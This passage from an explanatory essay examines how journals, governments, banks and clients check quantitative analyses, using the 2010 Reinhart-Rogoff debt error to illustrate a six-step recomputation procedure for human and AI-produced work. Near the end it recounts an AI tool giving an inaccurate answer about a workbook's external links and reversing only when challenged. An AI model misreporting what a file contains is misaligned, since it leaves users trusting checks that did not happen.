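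| Statistical models in large US banks | None, though regulators recommend validation | Language models and AI agents excluded |

### What economics journals check

The American Economic Association, which published the 2010 debt study, now has much stricter rules. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026 version) requires authors to provide data and code before a journal accepts their paper. They must include the programs that turned the raw data into the dataset they analysed, so a reader could see where New Zealand's early post-war years dropped out. Offering data "upon request" is generally not acceptable if the authors decide who gets it. The association's data editor then checks that the code reproduces the results.

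The policy does not mention AI. An author who used an agent must deposit the code it wrote, but the policy does not specifically require the prompts or the log of rejected versions.

The AEA Data Editor says that a laboratory staffed mostly by Cornell undergraduates, each with about 20 hours of training, checks around 400 articles a year. It has written 4,470 reports on roughly 2,800 manuscripts, so authors often had to fix their files and resubmit. The laboratory's budget is likely to shrink.

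Reinhart and Rogoff's study appeared in *Papers and Proceedings*, whose articles fall under the same policy but get only a cursory review. The American Economic Association's *Papers and Proceedings Deposit Evaluation*, the checklist for the 2025 issue, describes the check as more limited than the one for peer-reviewed papers. A similar study published there today would come with its workbook but might not be fully rerun. Having the workbook would still make a large difference, because lack of access to it was the main reason the 2010 error lasted three years.

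In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 110 articles from leading journals and reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. But when they changed analytic choices, only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. A journal that only reruns the code would miss the other 28%. More experienced teams found the results less robust, which suggests that the outcome of a robustness check depends partly on who does it.

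### Official analysis in Britain and the United States

British officials work under *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, the government's network of analysts. Its rule is "All analysis shall be assured", where "shall" marks a mandatory requirement. One person does the analysis and another, the assurer, reviews it. The assurer looks at the analyst's checks and decides whether to do more, so rebuilding the result is optional. When a consultant does the work, the department that commissioned it remains accountable for meeting these requirements.

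The book treats AI as a "black box", a system whose inner workings are hard to see, and puts extra emphasis on expert validation of its output. This advice suits a system that predicts, say, which tax returns are fraudulent, but it is less suited to a language model that writes a spreadsheet, because a reviewer can inspect the formulas as if a person had written them.

Even a department with formal quality assurance can miss a serious error. The book mentions that the Department for Education made one in the national funding formula for schools for 2024–25, and that its checks did not detect it. The department commissioned an independent review and published the results. One acknowledged error is not enough to estimate an error rate. HM Revenue and Customs has a team that reviews a sample of its most important models, and findings from such a sample could provide an estimate.

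American federal agencies have had a reproducibility standard since 2002, when the White House Office of Management and Budget issued its *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity*. Influential results must be "capable of being substantially reproduced", so a qualified outsider who used the same data and methods would get similar results. Agencies do not have to reproduce the results themselves. The office argued that openness was useful less for detecting errors than for letting the public see how far a result depended on the agency's analytic choices. Such choices accounted for most of the error in the debt study, published eight years later.

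The guidelines also cover outside research. An agency that bases a major regulation on published studies must first assess whether the studies meet the standard, even if they are peer-reviewed. Reinhart and Rogoff's study would probably have failed, because the data they posted did not show how they had used it. But the guidelines bind executive agencies, so they would not have applied to Paul Ryan's budget plan, which came from a committee of Congress.

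An agency might have escaped the requirement too. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019), information is influential if, without it, the same decision would be hard to reach or would lose its fundamental scientific or statistical basis. Ryan's next budget dropped the citation and still proposed large cuts, so the 2010 figure, though famous, might not count as influential under the first part of this test. Because the test depends on what decision-makers needed, it can miss a figure they used mainly to persuade other people.

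The 2019 memo is also evidence of weak compliance. Many agencies had copied the general definition of "influential" without adapting it to their own work, and only some had robust peer review, 15 years after the office had issued detailed requirements for it. The memo also asks agencies to publish specialised computer code, a request the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed in *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act*. In February 2026 the House passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, which would require agencies to base their rules and guidance on the best reasonably available evidence.

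### AI purchases, records, banks and consultants

Rules written for AI mostly deal with other problems. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to buy language models that put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, in order to prevent political bias (Government Executive, 2025). A critique in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, objects that vendors may evaluate their own performance. Even a strict outside test of the product would not cover the spreadsheets officials later made with it.

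People checking how an AI system reached a number may find that its records no longer exist. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, explains when American agencies must keep such records. Prompts and outputs are likely to be federal records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. But an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency could therefore file an AI-written report and lawfully delete the prompts and log behind it, unless it had another reason to keep them.

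Banks have the most developed tradition of checking models. Regulators use "model" to mean a quantitative method for estimating things such as credit losses. In April 2026, three American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough standing to force changes, and says that validation generally comes before a model's first use. The guidance is not enforceable, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

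It also excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. If an agent built a workbook of averages like Reinhart and Rogoff's for a bank, both exclusions would apply. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

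Contracts with consultants could go further than any of these rules. In the Australian review of the jobseeker compliance system, Deloitte needed the department's consent before using a language model on the computer code, according to the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025). The Department of Finance was also considering whether the faulty citations were a "Significant Event" under the contract. Deloitte argued that they were not, because they had no material adverse impact on the matters listed in the contract. A client learns from consent and notification that a consultant used AI or made a mistake, but neither helps it find the mistake. In a 2026 report for the Western Australian government on merging three universities, Deloitte disclosed its use of AI and still printed wrong totals. A client that wants to recompute the results needs a clause requiring the consultant to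 deliver the workbook, code, prompts and logs.

### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure combines parts of these rules and adds the recomputation that they leave out.

1. Grade the analysis by the decision it serves. Give it the top grade if a large or hard-to-reverse decision depends on it, or if it is the only evidence cited for an important claim.
2. Obtain the source data and the code or workbook. For AI-produced work, also obtain the prompts and the complete log.
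3. Count the records in the source data, and count them again in the final calculation.
4. Recompute the main figure without seeing the published answer or the original code. Decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.
5. Vary the main analytic choices, and leave out each country, office or group in turn.
6. Name the person who signs for the result, and list the steps that person's team completed or skipped.

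The first step grades an analysis by the decisions that depend on it, regardless of how complicated the analysis is. Thorne and Collins report that in a 2024 parliamentary count in Putney, London, a spreadsheet fault led officials to announce a total that was missing 6,558 votes. In Gallatin County, another spreadsheet error made taxpayers overpay by $8.5 million, and the correction forced cuts to the fire department's budget. Both calculations would get the top grade because of the decisions that depended on them, even though regulators might class them as simple arithmetic.

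### The procedure applied to the 2010 figure

Ryan's plan for fiscal 2013 cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth, so Reinhart and Rogoff's result gets the top grade. The second step is to ask for the workbook, which Reinhart and Rogoff shared when the critics requested it in 2013.

Counting the rows in the averaging formula then exposes the coding error in about a minute, because there are 15 where there should be 20, one for each country. Counting country-years reveals more. The paper reports 96 with debt above 90% of GDP, but the published average uses only 71, and the workbook contains 110. The difference between 71 and 96 is Belgium's 25 years, and the difference between 96 and 110 is 14 early post-war years from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Someone who counted only the rows would have repaired the formula and missed these 14 years.

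The fourth step shows how much the faults matter. The paper does not explain its averaging method, so a checker would have to choose one. With all the data included, country weighting gives 1.9% and country-year weighting gives 2.2%. These results differ by 0.3 points, but both are at least two points above the published −0.1%. The cause would still be unclear, since the checkers might have made a mistake, but nobody should put the published figure in a budget until the gap has been explained.

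The fifth step is to recalculate the average from the original seven national growth rates, leaving out one country at a time. Dropping New Zealand moves the average from −0.1% to 1.2%. Dropping any other country gives a result between −0.6% and 0.3%. The result therefore depends on one country, which the earlier count showed had supplied a single year. New Zealand still belongs in the data, so 1.2% is not a better estimate of growth under high debt.

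That year is 1951, so the checker knows which number to compare with a second source. New Zealand's own historical statistics show a boom in 1951, while the workbook shows a slump. The procedure would uncover the possible dating error only at this point, and only if someone follows up the warning.

Weighting the same seven countries by their number of years instead of equally raises the average from −0.1% to 1.7%, which is another warning sign. The corrected data give a much more stable average. With all ten countries and all their years, weighting countries equally gives 1.9%, and leaving out any one country gives between 1.7% and 2.4%. Dropping New Zealand now makes almost no difference.

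| Fault in the 2010 figure | Found by a rerun? | Found by counting? | Found by recomputing? | Found by varying the choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula five rows too short | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the test includes Belgium |
| Excluded post-war years | No | Yes | Yes | Gives a warning |
| Miscopied New Zealand growth rate | No | No | Yes | No |
| Undisclosed country weighting | No | No | Yes, since the checker has to choose a method | Yes |
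| Boom possibly in the wrong year | No | No | No | Gives a warning |

Rerunning the workbook reveals none of the five, because it returns −0.1% every time. Belgium appears in the first row because deleting its growth rate from the workbook would leave the average unchanged. The rate should affect the average, so this is a sign that the formula never used it.

Signing off an analysis does not catch arithmetic errors, but the signer should vouch for the sentence in the policy document as well as the number. Under that rule, anyone signing for the claim in Ryan's plan that the evidence was conclusive would have had to compare it with a paper that reported only an association. A signature gives little assurance without a list of checks behind it. Deloitte says a human has to sign off its analyses, yet its 2025 report for Wellington City Council in New Zealand double-counted staff.

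### Cost, confidential data and emergencies

There was time to recompute the 2010 figure independently, since Ryan's plan came about two years after the working paper. The most common objection to independent recomputation is that it takes too long, and an office could not fully recompute every number it produces, which is why the grading comes first. The Government Analysis Function's book likewise says that nobody needs to spend months assuring a simple analysis with a minor influence on a decision.

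AI strengthens this objection in one respect, because it increases the amount of work that needs checking. If an office uses AI to produce ten reports in the time it once took to write one, it has ten reports to check, and checking becomes the bottleneck. The office can use the hours it has saved to do the checking, but only if managers reserve those hours instead of filling them with more reports.

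Confidential data are harder to check, and the usual solution is to let an outsider review the analysis under the same secrecy rules as the original analysts. The Office of Management and Budget cites as an example the Health Effects Institute's 2000 reanalysis of two large studies of air pollution and mortality. The American Economic Association lets authors send a private copy of the data to its data editor or to a third party. If no outsider can have access, federal agencies must carry out "especially rigorous robustness checks" and disclose their sources and methods. These checks are weaker because the agency would be checking its own work, but they do address the kind of fault that mattered most in 2010.

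British, federal and banking guidance all allow for emergencies in which a decision has to come before the check. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators suggest that a bank using an unvalidated model should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and perhaps restrict its use. Counting the records and leaving out one group at a time take minutes, so there is seldom a reason to skip them. The other checks can follow the decision. The British book also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use an analysis. Putting one on every unchecked figure would keep people from using an emergency estimate indefinitely, and an office could extend the date once someone had recomputed the number.

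### Whether AI checking makes human recomputation unnecessary

Automated checking is already possible on a large scale. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes a workflow that collects a published paper's files, rebuilds the software it needs, runs the code and compares the output with the printed estimates. Xu and Yang applied it to a sample of 384 studies from the three top political science journals. Because the workflow reruns a paper's original calculations, it would have reproduced the −0.1% and passed it.

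AI agents can also do the steps that a rerun leaves out. They can count records, rebuild a result without seeing the original answer, and test dozens of alternatives for the price of a restaurant meal. Most routine analyses now get much less checking than that, and having a person repeat the agents' checks would often cost more than it was worth. The checker in the fourth step should be independent of the original analysis but doesn't have to be human.

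Nobody yet knows how independent one model is of another, or how often a model misses the kinds of mistake it tends to make. Asking the model that did the work to check it is clearly not enough. In *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the modelling expert Ian Schnoor recalls asking an AI tool whether a workbook contained links to other files. It gave the wrong answer, then changed its answer as soon as he pointed out the links. He thinks AI tools became capable of building strong financial models only in February 2026, and that people still need to check them closely.

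For a top-grade analysis, an agent built on a different model can sensibly do the counting, the first recomputation and the variations without seeing the published figure. A person then recomputes the headline number from the source data and checks the most influential values against a second source. For the 2010 figure, the person would have averaged 110 growth rates and looked up what happened to New Zealand's economy in 1951.
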